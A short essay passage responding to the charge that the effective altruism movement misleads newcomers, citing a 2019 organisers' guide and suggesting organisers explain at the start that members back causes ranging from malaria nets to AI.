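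The charge of misleading newcomers is the easiest to address. A 2019 guide for local organisers, which Gleiberman quotes, warns that people who hear only about poverty may feel cheated when they arrive at an event about something more speculative. Organisers can explain at the start that some members fund malaria nets, others work on AI, and many disagree about which is better. Anyone who only wants to fund nets can give directly to the Against Malaria Foundation without joining the movement.
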